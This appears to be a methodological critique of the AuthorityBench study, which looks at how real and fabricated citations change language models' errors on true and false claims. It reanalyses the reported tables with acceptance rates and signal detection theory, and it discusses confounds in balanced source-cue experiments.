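|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.83 | 43.76 | 22.29 | 39.89 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.63 | 37.27 | 19.64 | 21.01 |
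| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.13 | 47.11 | 14.98 | 17.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.53 | 22.73 | 10.20 | 11.21 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.89 | 40.63 | 3.81 | 21.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.00 | 24.14 | 3.66 | 42.24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.04 | 16.28 | 3.23 | 19.40 |

For three models, the reported rise doesn't match the difference between the two rates beside it, which is 22.93 points for Llama, 4.74 for Phi-4 and 4.14 for Gemma 3. Only these three models answered the whole set, so the researchers may have subtracted their whole-set baselines from their sample rates. The discrepancies are all below one point and don't change the direction of any result.

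Khurana and colleagues reasonably interpret the rise as models denying correct facts, but the judge gave the same label to replies that rejected a true claim and replies that accepted it and then added something false.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. In GPT 5.4 mini, errors rose by 15.57 points with real citations and 19.64 with fabricated ones. In DeepSeek V3.2, they rose by 2.77 and 3.23 points, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the increase in these two models therefore came from having a citation at all, and fabrication added little or nothing. This is unsurprising, since the models were given only an author, a venue and a year, and fabricated details of this kind look much like real ones.

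### Errors on false claims

On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the error rate by 13.85 points in Llama, by 6.52 in Claude Haiku, and by an amount between those two in GPT 5.4 mini. They raised the error rate in Phi-4 and both Gemma models, by up to 4.57 points. DeepSeek showed no clear change.

Averaging over true and false claims hides this interaction. The benchmark has equal numbers of each, so the average effect of a fabricated citation on Claude Haiku's error rate is (14.98 − 6.52) / 2, or about 4.2 points. The same calculation gives about 4.2 points for Llama and at most 4.1 for Gemma 3 4B. Khurana and colleagues report that citations increased errors on average in every model, and their figures support this. But the average doesn't distinguish Gemma 3, which got worse on both kinds of claim, from Llama, which got much worse on true claims and better on false ones. Llama's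 pattern is also what one would expect if the model had simply become more suspicious of every claim.

The results on false claims also depend on an unstated baseline. The researchers measure some changes from the error rate on uncited claims of the same kind and others from the rate on all uncited claims, and they don't specify which they used for their chart of false claims. For Claude Haiku, the choice would reverse the result. A fall of 6.52 points from its rate on uncited false claims (17.00 percent) gives 10.48 percent, while the same fall from its overall uncited rate (24.66 percent) gives 18.14 percent, which is higher than 17.00.

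The baseline for false claims fits the other results better. With the overall baseline, Llama's average error rate with fabricated citations would be about 30.1 percent, just below its uncited average of 30.25 percent. That would contradict the finding that citations raise the average error rate in every model.

Khurana and colleagues suggest that a model's behaviour without citations influences how it responds to them. Phi-4, Claude Haiku and Gemma 4 made more errors on uncited true claims than on uncited false ones, which is the reverse of what the researchers expected. But this tendency doesn't predict the split. With fabricated citations, errors on false claims fell in Claude Haiku and rose in the other two. Among the four models with the expected pattern, errors fell in Llama and GPT 5.4 mini, rose in Gemma 3 and barely changed in DeepSeek. (In discussing this point, the researchers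 also group GPT 5.4 mini with the reversed models, although its rates of 17.63 percent on true claims and 21.01 on false ones follow the expected pattern.)

### Is a true claim with a fabricated citation always the worst case?

The AuthorityBench paper's tables contradict its most prominent finding, that a true claim with a fabricated citation is the "highest-hallucination condition" in every model. Two of the seven models erred more often on false claims with no citation. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42.24 percent of these claims and on 24.14 percent of true claims with fabricated citations. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 19.40 and 16.28 percent.

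The researchers may have meant only the conditions with citations, although the chart they cite for the finding includes the uncited ones. Even so, the finding doesn't hold for Gemma 3. Fabricated citations raised its error rate on false claims, so that rate must exceed the baseline. Whether the baseline is the 42.24 percent for false claims or the 30.99 percent for all claims, it is well above 24.14 percent. The result for DeepSeek is less clear. Citations hardly changed its error rate on false claims, so the rate would be about 19 or 16 percent, depending on the baseline.

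The weaker claim that fabricated citations always do more damage to true claims than to false ones, regardless of the final error rate, also seems to fail. The largest rise on false claims, 4.57 points, comes from either Gemma 3 4B or Phi-4 Mini, the two models that answered the whole set. Their rises on true claims were only 3.66 and 3.81 points.

The two models that contradict the headline finding also show why error rates in different conditions are hard to compare. A model's error rate on true claims with fabricated citations combines the effect of the citations with the model's error rate on true claims without them. Phi-4's error rate was 35.89 percent without citations and 40.63 percent with fabricated ones. Gemma 4's rate with fabricated citations was much lower, at 22.73 percent, but the citations had more than twice as large an effect as they did on Phi-4.

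The tables do support the narrower conclusion that all seven models had higher error rates on true claims with a fabricated citation than on true claims without one, by about 3 to 22 points. Five of the seven also had higher error rates on true claims with a fabricated citation than on uncited false claims.

### Subject, format and prestige

General knowledge was the weakest subject for every model. With fabricated citations, Llama made errors on 77.92 percent of true general-knowledge claims, Claude Haiku on 77.39 percent and GPT 5.4 mini on 68.90 percent. The borrowed citations don't affect these figures, because the researchers used them only in the real-citation condition.

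Citations generally had the smallest effect on legal claims, but in at least two models the effect depended heavily on the citation's own subject. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 6.99 percent of legal claims with legal citations and on 35.69 percent with citations from other subjects. Gemma 4 31B's error rate on legal claims was 11.33 percentage points higher with citations from other subjects. Khurana and colleagues suspect that the distinctive form of a legal citation, with its case names and abbreviations, makes models require more evidence. Alternatively, the real legal citations may fit their claims unusually well, since both come from CaseHOLD.

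Outside law, the evidence about matching subjects is less consistent. Claude Haiku was insensitive to whether the citation came from the claim's own subject. For Gemma 3 4B, AuthorityBench reports in one passage that citations from other subjects raised errors by 0.8 to 4.5 points in three subjects, and in another that the increase was 5.07 to 7.88 points in all four. The passages may describe different sets of prompts, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

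Citation format changed error rates by 4 to 17 points, depending on the model. Opening with "According to" produced the highest or second-highest error rate in five of the seven models. Giving only an author and a year produced the lowest rate in six, sometimes lower than with no citation. Footnotes lowered errors by 2.63 points in Gemma 3 but raised them by 5.47 in Phi-4, so no single format was safest for every model.

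Prestige made almost no difference to error rates. Among fabricated citations, error rates differed by 0.53 to 3.68 points between the best and worst tiers, and no model's errors rose or fell steadily from one tier to the next. Claude Haiku had a larger gap of 7.84 points on general knowledge, also without a steady trend. The region suggested by the author's surname changed error rates by 0.7 to 1.9 points in the models that answered the whole set. Older citations tended to cause slightly more errors than recent ones, by 2 points at most.

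### Was AuthorityBench the first full crossing?

Khurana and colleagues describe AuthorityBench as the first benchmark to cross true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in a fully balanced design, and they repeat this in the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They also say that no earlier work had tested true claims with fabricated citations. This holds for FalseCite, their closest predecessor, because Mao and colleagues used only false claims.

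*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added authoritative references only to incorrect answers. Accuracy still rose by 8 percent on one dataset of human preferences, which the researchers attribute to models rechecking an answer when it comes with a claim of authority. Rechecking could also explain the fall in errors on false claims in Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini. But like FalseCite, the experiment couldn't detect harm from adding references to correct answers. In AuthorityBench, the corresponding harm was larger than the benefit.

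*Belief in Authority* (2026) reviews several designs from 2024. It reports that one team added fake references to pairs of answers, another inserted information about experts into identical pairs of sentences, and a third used prompts such as "I am an expert". These experiments vary whether an authority is present, not whether a cited work exists. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied a third factor, the expertise of the person endorsing an answer.

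AuthorityBench was not the first experiment to vary truth and attribution together. The strongest counterexample is KaBLE, a set of tests in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), which came two years earlier. KaBLE presents factual and false statements, sometimes plainly and sometimes as something that a speaker asserts, knows or believes. In some tasks the believer is the user, and in others it is someone called Mary or James. However, nothing about Mary or James makes one a better source than the other, and the attributions aren't citations. In 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues had also paired right and wrong statements with reliable and unreliable sources, but in a model's training data and in unequal numbers. None of this earlier work contradicts the specific claim about citations.

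*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a closely related study from the same month, gives models conflicting numerical estimates from several sources in a group conversation. It varies how one source presents its methods, whether its statistics are valid or impossible, and whether zero, one, two or three other sources agree with it. One impossible statistic is a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 observations. For a proportion near one half, the interval should be about 4 points wide. A careful reader, or in principle a model, could therefore spot the fabrication without looking anything up, which is rarely true of AuthorityBench's citations.

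The outcome is also different. If the other sources average 10, the source in question gives 20 and the model answers 15, the model scores (15 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.5 because its answer is halfway between the others' average and that source's value. The score measures how much the model relies on the source relative to the others, and the calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

*Trust in Information in the Age of Generative AI* (Drohomirecki, 2026), a student thesis at Delft University of Technology, comes closer in structure but is dated 19 June 2026, after AuthorityBench. It combined three factors: whether a statement was true, whether a person or an AI system had written it, and whether a label revealed which. There were 80 statements, 20 for each combination of truth and author. Llama 3.1 8B played 500 invented young adults, who each judged five statements, and Drohomirecki analyzed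 only the 124 who had seen all four combinations.

The labels had a clear effect on trust, which the invented participants rated from 1 to 7. Labels lowered the average rating for true statements written by AI from 5.38 to 3.88 and raised it for true statements written by people from 4.62 to 5.01. Accuracy was at least 82.5 percent in every condition and reached 100 percent in some, so the experiment had little room to detect an effect on judgments of truth. Drohomirecki always labeled text correctly as written by AI or by people, so the thesis varied whether readers saw the source but not whether the stated source was genuine.

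## Do more errors mean poorer judgement or more suspicion?

In AuthorityBench, fabricated citations raised the average error rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 4 percentage points, and that of Gemma 3 4B perhaps by nearly as much. The average combines two kinds of error, rejecting true claims and accepting false ones, so it can rise by 4 points for different reasons. A model may become suspicious of everything, and so reject more true claims but accept fewer false ones, or it may become worse at telling true claims from false ones, and so make more errors of both kinds.

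### From errors to acceptance

Suppose that every error is a wrong verdict on the claim. An error on a true claim is then a rejection, so the error rate is 1 minus the acceptance rate. An error on a false claim is an acceptance, so the error rate is the acceptance rate. With C at +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, one formula covers both:

error = ½ − C × (acceptance − ½)

The linear model of acceptance was μ + αC + βS + γCS. Multiplying it by C turns αC into α and γCS into γS, because C × C is always 1. Substituting it into the formula gives

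error = (½ − α) − (μ − ½)C − γS − βCS

The coefficient of S has changed from β to −γ, and the coefficient of CS from γ to −β, so the source's main effect and the interaction have changed places. The other two terms have also swapped, so the truth effect, α, now sets the average error rate, and the model's general readiness to accept claims, μ, now appears as a difference between errors on true and false claims.

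The invented model from the earlier tables has an error rate on true claims of 5 percent when the source is reliable and 25 percent when it is unreliable. On false claims, the rates are 50 and 10 percent. On average, a reliable source raises the error rate by 10 points, from 17.5 to 27.5 percent. This increase reflects the interaction in the acceptance rates, where a reliable source raises acceptance more for false claims than for true ones. The 30-point average effect of source on acceptance appears as an interaction in the error rates, because a reliable source lowers errors by 20 points on true claims and raises them by 40 on false ones.

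The source follower, which accepts everything from reliable sources and nothing from unreliable ones, is the extreme case. In a balanced test, it gets half of the claims from each kind of source wrong. An analyst who compared only average error rates would find no effect of the source, even though the source alone determines the model's answers.

The next table converts AuthorityBench's error rates into acceptance rates. For the reported changes on false claims, it uses the more likely baseline, each model's error rate on uncited false claims. The largest reported rise on false claims, 4.57 points, belongs to either Gemma 3 4B or Phi-4 Mini, and the table assigns it to Gemma 3 4B.

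| Model | True claims accepted, uncited → fabricated citation | False claims accepted, uncited → fabricated citation | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.87% → 52.89% | 17.00% → 10.48% | −10.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.17% → 56.24% | 39.89% → 26.04% | −18.4 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80.00% → 75.86% | 42.24% → 46.81% | +0.2 points |

Claude and Llama accepted fewer claims, both true and false, when a fabricated citation was present. Gemma 3 accepted about as many claims with the citation as without it, but more of them were false.

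Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation works as a credibility check in some model families, where errors on false claims fell, and as an endorsement by an authority in others, where they rose. The acceptance rates fit the first explanation but not the second, because an endorsement should make a model accept more claims, both true and false. Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 made more errors on both kinds. If their errors on true claims were rejections, the citations made these models worse at telling true from false rather than more deferential.

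### Percentage points and log-odds

The citation lowered Claude's acceptance rate by 15 points for true claims and by 6.5 for false ones. But Claude accepted only 17 percent of false claims to begin with, so that rate had much less room to fall. The larger drop for true claims therefore does not by itself show that the citation damaged Claude's judgement.

Log-odds avoid this limit because they have no upper or lower bound. The log-odds of a proportion p, also called its logit, are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 percent. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises 50 percent to 73 percent, but 90 percent only to 96 percent. In log-odds, Claude's acceptance fell by 0.63 for true claims and by 0.56 for false ones, so changing the scale removes most of the interaction even though the answers are the same.

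The same thing happens to the invented model, whose source effects of 20 and 40 points become 1.85 and 2.20 in logits.

Changing the scale can alter the size of a change in acceptance rate but not its direction. If Gemma 3's acceptance fell for true claims and rose for false ones, there is an interaction on every scale that keeps the rates in order. When both rates move in the same direction, as they do in Claude and Llama, the size of the interaction depends on the scale, and sometimes its sign does too. The researcher needs a reason to prefer one scale, which requires some theory of how a model gets from evidence to a verdict.

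### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, developed to study human perception, is one such theory. It assumes that each claim gives the model some amount of evidence that the claim is true. The amounts for true and false claims form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for true claims centred higher. The model accepts a claim if the evidence for it exceeds a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the model demands more evidence than a neutral judge would, and a negative c means that it demands less. If H is the acceptance rate for true claims and F is the acceptance rate for false ones, and both curves have the same spread, then

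d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. A model that accepts 84 percent of true claims and 16 percent of false ones therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

If that model's threshold rises by one standard deviation, it accepts 50 percent of true claims and about 2 percent of false ones. Its d′ is still 2 because the curves haven't moved, but its c is now 1 and its accuracy has dropped from 84 to 74 percent. The model makes many more errors but is no worse at telling true claims from false ones.

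Real models can also have similar accuracy for opposite reasons. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two models on a benchmark that tests how well an assistant decides when to call an outside tool. The models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The models were about equally good at distinguishing examples that needed the tool from those that didn't, so the researchers conclude that gemma-2-9b should call it more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

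The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent, because z is infinite there. Researchers often use a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of accepted claims and 1 to each total number of claims. For a model that accepts none of 100 false claims, F becomes 0.5/101 and z(F) is about −2.58.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 with a fabricated citation

The uncertainty about the baseline for the 6.52-point fall in Claude's errors on false claims matters a great deal for d′.

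| Condition | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 67.87% | 17.00% | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated citation, fall measured from uncited false claims | 52.89% | 10.48% | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| Fabricated citation, fall measured from all uncited claims | 52.89% | 18.14% | 0.98 | 0.42 |

If the fall starts from the error rate on uncited false claims, Claude mainly became more suspicious. Its average error rate rose from 24.6 to 28.8 percent. Raising the threshold c to 0.59 while holding d′ at 1.42 would have produced an error rate of 27.5 percent, so suspicion accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase.

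If the fall starts from the error rate on all uncited claims, Claude lost much of its ability to tell true claims from false ones. Its average error rate would rise by about 8 points, to 32.6 percent, and the change in c would account for little more than 1 of those points.

The milder reading is more likely, because the other would contradict the finding by Khurana and colleagues that citations raised the average error rate in every model. Under the other reading, both Llama and Gemma 3 would be exceptions. Gemma 3's error rate on false claims with fabricated citations would be at most 30.99 + 4.57 = 35.56 percent. Averaged with its 24.14 percent on true claims, that gives less than 29.9 percent, which is below its uncited rate of 30.99 percent. This is still only an inference, since the researchers' summary statements don't always match their tables.

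On the milder reading, the three models that looked alike in their average error rates come apart. Claude's d′ fell by only 0.09, while its c rose by 0.35. Llama became much more suspicious and also less discerning, with d′ falling from 1.07 to 0.80 and c rising from −0.28 to 0.24. If Gemma 3 had the 4.57-point rise, its d′ fell from 1.04 to 0.78 while its c stayed within about 0.01 of where it started. (If the rise was Phi-4's, the same description fits Phi-4, whose d′ would have fallen by 0.27.)

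Claude's small loss of sensitivity may not be real. With about 3,750 prompts in each cell, the margin of error on the change in d′ is roughly 0.09, as large as the change. The margin of error on the change in c is about 0.05, far smaller than that change.

The assumption that every error is a wrong verdict is a bigger problem. AuthorityBench's judge checked only whether a reply contained a hallucination, so some of the errors on true claims may be replies that accepted the claim and then added something false. If such replies account for just 3.6 of the 15 points by which Claude's errors on true claims rose, H was really 56.5 percent and d′ didn't fall. An experiment can avoid this uncertainty by asking for a one-word verdict on the claim and scoring any further text separately.

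### Does signal detection theory suit language models?

Researchers can calculate d′ and c from two acceptance rates even if the theory does not describe how the model processes evidence. One way to test whether the theory fits is to change something that should affect only the threshold and see whether d′ stays the same.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) did this with six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their versions post-trained to act as assistants. The models judged whether a person or an AI system wrote each of a set of German texts. Laubrock reversed the order of the answer options in some prompts and told the models in others that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts came from AI. Neither change makes the texts easier to tell apart.

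The theory held approximately. The criterion, c, shifted in all 14 comparisons where the models' answers had enough room to vary, while d′ changed detectably in only 3 of them. Across all 72 comparisons, however, d′ changed detectably in 28, far more than chance would produce. A modest change in d′ alongside a large change in c, like Claude's, is therefore weak evidence that the model's judgement has worsened.

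In 23 of Laubrock's 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts. When H and F are both close to 0 or 100 percent, a handful of answers determines d′. Laubrock therefore used the difference between the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers, which gives every text a graded score even if the model's most likely answer never changes. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, and d′ is then √2 × z(AUC). This version of d′ doesn't depend on the threshold, and it works equally well for true and false claims, provided that researchers can read the model's probabilities.

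The assumption that both bell curves have the same spread has held up less well. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials in which three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered factual questions. The study used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the evidence for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Plotting z(H) against z(F) for a range of thresholds should give a straight line, with a slope of 1 if the two spreads are equal. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, ranging from about 0.5 to 0.85, so the evidence varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones.

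Unequal spreads would change the conclusion about Claude. If the spreads are equal, a rise in the threshold that lowers F from 17.00 to 10.48 percent should lower H from 67.87 to 56.5 percent. With a slope of 0.57, as for one of Cacioli's models, H should fall only to 61.5 percent. The observed 52.9 percent would then be almost 9 points below the prediction, instead of 3.6, and more of the fall would count as lost discrimination. With a slope of 1.3, the higher threshold would explain the whole fall in H. AuthorityBench has only one value each of H and F per condition, which isn't enough to estimate the slope. Cacioli's slopes may not apply to it either, because they describe a model's confidence in its own answers, not its verdicts on claims that someone else supplied.

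It is also unclear whether changing a prompt can move the criterion without also changing sensitivity. When Cacioli told two models to answer conservatively, their criteria barely moved, while their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. The instruction seems to have disrupted the task rather than made the models more cautious. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the equal-variance formulas to refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. It concludes that the instructions mostly changed how readily models refused. A source cue also changes the prompt, so it could affect either quantity, and an experiment has to measure both.

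Changing the model itself has separated the two more cleanly. Dong and colleagues asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a particular physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They shifted the models' internal activations in a direction that made "yes" more likely, then trained four models to imitate their own shifted copies. The criterion moved without a significant change in sensitivity.

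Even so, a model can have a higher criterion because it prefers the word "No", not because it doubts the claims. In the same experiments, Dong and colleagues detected this preference by reversing the question, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant approval. Of 16 models, four looked cautious almost entirely because they preferred "No", while the other twelve remained cautious after the researchers removed the effect of this preference. A test of source cues could similarly ask half the time whether the claim is true and half the time whether it is false.

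The value of c also depends on the claims in the test, because its zero point is the midpoint between the true and false claims used. Harder false claims would move the midpoint even if the model's threshold didn't change. A change in c between conditions with the same claims is informative, but a difference in c between benchmarks is much less so. Dong and colleagues found that a model's criterion on their test didn't consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks.

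### Flipped answers and the noise floor

Acceptance rates show only net changes, so some researchers count individual answers that flip. The usual flip rate is the share of answers that were right without the cue and became wrong with it. Kumar and Chopra's figures of 45 to 88 percent for answers credited to a "verified source" are flip rates of this kind.

Some answers would flip even without a cue, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of judging each of 100 claims correctly. On the first run it gets about 80 right. On a second run with the same prompts, it gets about 16 of those 80 wrong, a flip rate of about 20 percent. It also gets about 16 of the other 20 claims right, so its accuracy stays at about 80 percent, but a flip rate that counts only changes from right to wrong leaves those out.

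This background rate is the noise floor. If p is the chance of a right answer to a particular claim, the expected floor is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of p. Three models with 80 percent accuracy can have quite different floors:

| Chance of a right answer | Accuracy | Expected flip rate with no cue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every claim | 80% | 20% |
| 100% on half the claims, 60% on the rest | 80% | 15% |
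| 100% on four-fifths of the claims, 0% on the rest | 80% | 0% |

The floor can't exceed the model's ordinary error rate, which is 20 percent in all three cases, but accuracy doesn't otherwise determine it. Researchers have to measure it by running the no-source prompts at least twice and counting the flips between runs. A flip rate of 25 percent with a source cue would be strong evidence of an effect in the third model and much weaker evidence in the first.

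Both runs must use the same temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Cacioli found that Llama-3-Base answered 59.2 percent of a set of trivia questions correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and 33.6 percent at 2.0. If the baseline ran at 0.1 and the cued run at 2.0, many answers would flip for reasons unrelated to the cue.

A temperature of zero makes the answers nearly repeatable, but they may still change with prompt edits unrelated to sources. In Laubrock's experiment, the base version of OLMo 2 called 89 percent of short chat messages AI-written when the answer options were in one order and none when they were in the other. A control edit of about the same size that names no source, such as a neutral introductory phrase, is therefore a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of a source cue.

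Flip rates have to be calculated separately for true and false claims, for the same reason as error rates. A right answer can flip only to rejection if the claim is true, and only to acceptance if it is false. If AuthorityBench gave Claude the same true claims with and without fabricated citations, Claude must have switched to rejecting at least 22 percent of the claims it had accepted, because its acceptance rate fell 15 points from 68 percent. The share could be higher, since any flips from rejection to acceptance would have partly offset the fall.

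## Which confounds survive a balanced design?

Balancing a design makes the truth of the claims uncorrelated with the quality of the sources. It does not remove confounds, which are other properties that vary with a factor and could produce the effect credited to it. If the false claims contain more negations than the true ones, or the invented citations contain rarer names than the real ones, those differences remain even with equal numbers of items in every cell. Researchers have to find and control each one separately.

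### A citation is also a claim

"According to Lee et al. (2015), water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain" makes a claim about physics and a claim that Lee and colleagues reported it in 2015. If the experimenters invented the publication, the second claim is false, and a model that rejects the sentence may still judge the physical claim correctly on its own.

A hypothetical strict reader who knows every fact and every publication accepts a cited claim only if both the claim and the attribution are true. Suppose that in a balanced test, every real citation attached to a true claim supports that claim.

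| | Real citation | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | accepts, scored right | rejects, scored wrong |
| False claim | rejects, scored right | rejects, scored right |

The strict reader scores 75 percent, and all its errors are on true claims with invented citations. Khurana and colleagues emphasise this combination in AuthorityBench, where they describe the errors as denials of correct facts and blame faulty reasoning about authority. But the strict reader makes the same errors without denying any fact. No model without a search tool could check citations so thoroughly, but a model that distrusts citations it doesn't recognise would err in the same direction.

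Asking about the two assertions separately removes the ambiguity. The researcher can ask whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, whoever said so, and then whether Lee and colleagues reported it, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. Another solution is to keep the source out of the sentence that the model judges. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave models a multiple-choice question, added a separate sentence such as "A subject expert chose option C", and asked for a letter. A model can answer B without denying that an expert chose C. (Neither solution helps if the attribution changes what the claim itself means.)

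### Existing sources that don't support the claim

A cited work can exist without supporting the claim. Outside law, the real citations in AuthorityBench come from different collections than the claims, so even a citation on the right subject matches its claim only loosely. The dataset flags real citations attached to general-knowledge claims as not matching.

This benchmark can hardly test whether models can tell good citations from bad, because it contains few good ones. The strict reader would reject nearly every cited claim in it, whether the citation was real or invented. Real citations harmed GPT 5.4 mini's and DeepSeek V3.2's answers on true claims almost as much as fabricated ones did, but this is little evidence that the models can't tell good citations from bad.

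A better test would have three kinds of citation: existing works that support the claim, existing works about something else, and invented works. Supporting works are easy to find for true claims. FEVER, for example, builds its claims from Wikipedia sentences, so the relevant Wikipedia article is a natural source for the true ones.

Reliable works seldom support false claims, so real sources for them are much harder to find than for true claims. One option is to use outdated facts. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until July 2019. A newspaper article from 2018 would be a real source that supports this now-false claim. The true claims would then need equally old sources, or source age would become a new confound.

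### What the model can see of a source

A model without a search tool can't look up a citation, so unless it remembers the publication from training, it can respond only to the names, venue, year and format. In AuthorityBench these differ between real and fabricated citations, because only the real ones keep the authors and venues of actual publications.

A model that makes more errors with fabricated citations may seem to have detected the fabrication when it has only responded to an unusual mix of names and journals. Conversely, a model might recognise some real papers and trust them more, but an unrelated difference in format could cancel the effect.

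Researchers can control for this by building each invented citation from the author of one real paper, the journal of another and the year of a third, then checking that no such publication exists. The real and invented citations would then contain the same names, journals and years in the same proportions. Researchers can check the result with a simple classifier that sees only the citations. If it can separate real from invented citations using individual names or formats, the groups still differ in more than whether the publications exist.

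Real sources have a similar problem, because the reliable ones may also be the famous ones. A test that compares Reuters with an obscure conspiracy site varies both reliability and familiarity. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated the two by choosing 132 news outlets, 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two of reliability. The reliability scores combine several existing ratings. Across 13 models, popularity had about twice as much effect as reliability on how far answers moved, although both effects were weak. Comparing only famous reliable outlets with obscure unreliable ones could have made the effect of popularity look like an effect of reliability.

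### Differences in length, position and wording

Source cues often differ in more than the source they name. In the experiment by Ravikiran and Vohra, the expert "chose" an option but the student "guessed" it. A model that follows the expert more often may be responding to the verb, since someone who guesses is less likely to be right. The researchers acknowledge this, and treat the comparison between the expert and "most people" as cleaner because both "chose".

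Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, measured how much wording can affect a model's answers when the prompt names no source. They gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in six African languages and kept the 1,415 cases where the first answer was correct. A follow-up in English then presented a wrong option as either a possible answer or the correct one, with or without asking the model to verify it independently. The table gives the percentage of cases where the model switched to the wrong option, averaged over three sets of wordings.

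| | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Named as a possible answer | 54.1 | 26.8 |
| Named as the correct answer | 74.7 | 67.0 |

Suppose a researcher compares "An expert says that the correct answer is C" with "A forum user suggests C, but please check this yourself". The first corresponds to the 74.7 percent cell and the second to the 26.8 percent cell. A gap of almost 48 points could appear even if the model ignored who was speaking, and the researcher would attribute it to the expert.

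The request to verify lowered switching by 27 points when the follow-up named a possible answer, but by only 8 when it named a correct one. A study that makes such a request has to use it in every condition, including the no-source baseline, and the results then apply to prompts that contain it.

Matched wording changes only the source's name and keeps the verb, punctuation and position fixed. One matched sentence isn't enough, because the size of an effect depends on the wording. In *AfriSyCo*, calling the option correct raised switching by 42.5 points in one set of wordings and by 20.1 in another. Researchers should therefore write several sentences and use each with every source.

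Filler sentences control for the added length. Ravikiran and Vohra used "This question was selected from an evaluation set", and accuracy was 49.9 percent with it and 49.2 percent without it. The first figure leaves out invalid replies, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the additional text apparently did little harm by itself. However, the filler doesn't name an option, while "A subject expert chose option C" puts the letter C just before the request for an answer. A model might repeat the letter because it is recent. To test this, a researcher could use a stricter filler that mentions option C without recommending it, and count how often the model switches to C.

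Half of AuthorityBench's 40 templates are for multiple-choice claims and half are for other claims. Science and medicine use the first set, while law and general knowledge use the second, so a difference between science and law could come from the templates rather than the subject. The templates can't explain the contrast between general knowledge, the weakest subject, and law, where citations had the least effect, because both use the same set.

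### Surface signs of false claims

People who write false claims for a dataset tend to word them in characteristic ways. In FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, annotators often made a true sentence false by negating it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on the claims alone, and it was right 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. In the training data, 83 percent of occurrences of "did not" and 90 percent of occurrences of "yet to" were in refuted claims.

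A classifier might also do well because it encodes facts about the world. To check this, the researchers compared two versions of a simpler classifier. The version that started from pretrained word embeddings, which carry some world knowledge, scored 57.3 percent, and the version that started from random numbers scored 54.1 percent. Most of the success therefore seems to come from patterns in FEVER itself.

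TruthfulQA has the opposite pattern because its questions concern popular misconceptions, so the right answer is often some version of "No, that doesn't happen". According to the *Judging by the Cover* project page, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. Someone who picked the answer that opened with a negation, and guessed at random when both or neither did, would be right 59.5 percent of the time without reading the questions. A bias against negated sentences would therefore raise a model's score on FEVER and lower it on TruthfulQA.

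In a crossed design, wording that is more common in false claims than in true ones inflates the apparent effect of truth. If a model keeps rejecting false claims from reliable sources, an analyst might conclude that it was relying on what it knew despite the sources' authority, when it was only responding to a phrase such as "did not".

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA paired one correct answer with several wrong ones. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains that many of the answers were paraphrases of each other, written to help score free-form replies. A model could beat chance by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision procedure could in theory reach 79.6 percent without seeing the question, although an actual implementation reached only 66.6 percent. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has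 one correct and one incorrect answer per question.

The new version removed the paraphrases but left other signs of which answer was correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the answer pairs without their questions. It picked the correct answer in 83 percent of the other half.

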